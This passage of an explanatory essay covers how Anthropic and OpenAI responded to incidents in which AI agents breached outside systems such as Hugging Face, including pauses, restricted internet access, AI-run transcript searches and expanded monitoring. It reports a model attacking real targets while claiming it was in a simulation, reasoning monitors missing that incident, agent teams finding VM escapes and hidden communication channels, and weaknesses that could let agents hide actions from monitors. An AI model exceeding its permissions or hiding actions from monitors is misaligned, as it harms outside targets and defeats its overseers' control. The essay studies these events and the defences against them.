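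By the spring, Anthropic was also producing training environments faster than it could vet them, so in April it froze changes to them for about a month. During the freeze it found problems in more than 10 percent of the environments it was using. Anthropic accepted the loss of speed while it rebuilt its review process, whereas the volume argument for a fast handover implies that a developer in this position would automate the checking.

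### What changed after October

OpenAI resumed training under tighter restrictions, described in its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23. Frontier models no longer have live internet access during training, and agents may communicate only with agents that OpenAI has approved. By November 18, OpenAI was monitoring every internal deployment in which a model uses tools. Before July, it had monitored many of its frontier training runs and most of its coding agents, but not the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack.

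On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next model until at least January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models, which would be a different step from delaying pretraining.

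Anthropic has also moved dozens of engineers from work on model capabilities to safety, security and monitoring teams, and more than 100 other employees are following, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). The company has fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and is gradually replacing outside software components with its own. Shlegeris had suggested that a developer might do this for fear of flaws in off-the-shelf software. If Claude writes the replacements, as it wrote most of Scion, this security measure will increase the amount of critical infrastructure built by AI.

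Under another new rule, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Business Standard's description of the rule doesn't mention operations, so Anthropic might still be able to use the model for on-call work during that time.

### AI investigates AI

After OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic checked whether Claude had done anything similar. It used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model wrote and did) and found three incidents. But the search missed some transcripts from tests with internet access. Anthropic discovered this in August while assembling files for METR, and those transcripts contained the fourth incident.

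Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. This search found the same four incidents and no others as bad or worse.

People couldn't have read all 9.2 million transcripts in any reasonable time. At five minutes each, reading them would take about 767,000 hours, or a year's work for more than 380 people. Some would need far longer than five minutes, since each run in the four incidents contained 10 to 34 hours of activity.

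Claude needed broad read access for this job but no permission to change anything. The risk was that it would wrongly clear another copy of Claude, and Anthropic's tests show how that could happen. During its break-in, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it wasn't. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact, and they missed this incident because the reasoning led them to classify the harm as not real. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the same behavior.

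Human investigators didn't do much better at first. In July, Anthropic said Claude had apparently attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the exercise. The company later withdrew this explanation and said it shouldn't have made such strong claims based on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs. Human reviewers also sometimes dismissed correct warnings from automated monitors during training, which kept flawed environments in use for longer. Anthropic is now making warnings harder for people to dismiss, which gives the monitors somewhat more influence.

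OpenAI went furthest during its September pause. It set up teams of agents, running on the models best at hacking, to look for ways out of its training environments. They found previously unknown software flaws, ways to escape virtual machines, and hidden channels that agents could use to communicate. OpenAI fixed the problems, resumed training and set aside a lot of computing power for more of these tests.

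ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that the pause covered "internal inference" (internal use) of its frontier models. If that included employees' everyday use, OpenAI worked without its best models for 11 days, except on security. OpenAI has also made AI-assisted security tests part of the safety cases it uses to decide whether training can continue, so its own rules now require AI's help with security before people can approve a training run.

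Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the company's tools had "secured us far beyond what we could have unassisted". OpenAI sells models for security work, so his judgment isn't impartial, but the agents did find flaws that OpenAI's staff had missed. OpenAI's use of these agents resembles Agent-4's constant testing of OpenBrain's defenses in *AI 2027*.

OpenAI intends to hand some of the response over to AI too. Staff currently decide whether to pause an activity after a serious alert. The company's "end goal" is fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems, which would be L3. A narrow version of this could be fairly safe, because staff could restart a training run interrupted by a false alarm. An agent that could also decide when to restart the run would have much more power.

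OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate is probably optimistic, since OpenAI used lessons from the incident to improve its monitor. In October, METR and Redwood reported finding several more weaknesses, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified the fixes.

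### Pausing in a race

Competition didn't prevent the pauses. In February, Anthropic had dropped its pledge to stop development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it still stopped some training that summer. OpenAI also held back work during those months, so neither company fell as far behind the other as it would have by pausing alone.

The later pauses are better tests. OpenAI said its September pause hurt it competitively, though it gave no figure. Anthropic announced its delay 11 days after an IPO that raised $81.3 billion, so it could probably afford to wait. It will also continue smaller-scale research, which should make up for part of the lost time. Amodei says the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on security by January.

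Public promises may have made these decisions easier, because a company has less to lose from a pause if it expects its rivals to slow down too. On September 12, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow the rate at which they make models more capable. Within nine hours, the four biggest developers had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

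Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called OpenAI's August pause a positive sign. In her view, pacing means taking enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, voluntarily or because it is required, rather than waiting a fixed period. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), which reported her comments, added that market pressure will partly determine how long such efforts last.

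Others don't trust the companies to set their own pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was ahead in the commercial race when Amodei made his proposal. A leader gives up less than its rivals if everyone slows down together. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic is still racing to build superintelligence and that its safety standards are "woefully inadequate".

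Amodei agrees that voluntary measures aren't enough. He wants federal law to require risk assessments before each new training run and before a company uses a model internally. The second requirement could directly affect the handover, because a developer would have to assess a model before its agents ran a cluster. But Congress would have to pass such a law, and President Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

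### How each camp can read the pauses

People who expect a fast handover can point out that the pauses were short. Suppose a developer has a serious incident every three months and pauses the handover for two weeks each time. It loses eight weeks a year, so a two-year handover takes about four months longer. That delay is much shorter than the decades for which AT&T kept its operators.

They can also point out that OpenAI used the time to find the weaknesses with agents, then resumed training with more automated monitoring than before. A company that has to defend itself against fast, persistent agents can't rely on people reading logs. By this reading, every incident gives security teams another reason to hand over monitoring and investigation.

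Those who expect a slow handover can reply that the pauses matter less than the conditions that remained after them. OpenAI had to move workloads one by one into more secure environments, and it now asks for stronger evidence of good behavior throughout training. Both companies reduced standing privileges and restricted internet access. Such limits would hinder an operations agent more than a model in training, because the model can practice on a stored copy of the web, while the agent has to work on the live cluster to repair it.

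Both companies also put more people on security, which suggests AI could not yet replace security staff. They imposed all these limits after incidents that mostly harmed outsiders or exposed research systems. Managers might react much more strongly if an agent that ran their clusters used its position to attack the company. But stopping that agent would also be harder, because they would need somebody else to run the clusters.

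The outcome so far is closest to the middle view's prediction that, after a serious incident, agents will keep the work but with narrower permissions. Models went back to training and testing, but with less access and more monitoring. This only partly tests the prediction, because neither company had to decide whether to take operations back from agents that were already running them.

The next evidence may come from how long the restrictions last. OpenAI plans to keep frontier training offline until its safeguards "justify broader internet access", but it hasn't explained what would be enough, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. If OpenAI restored access soon after a rival pulled ahead, without much new evidence of safety, the fast camp's view of competition would look stronger. The slow camp would have a better case if the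 restrictions stayed in place while OpenAI was clearly behind.
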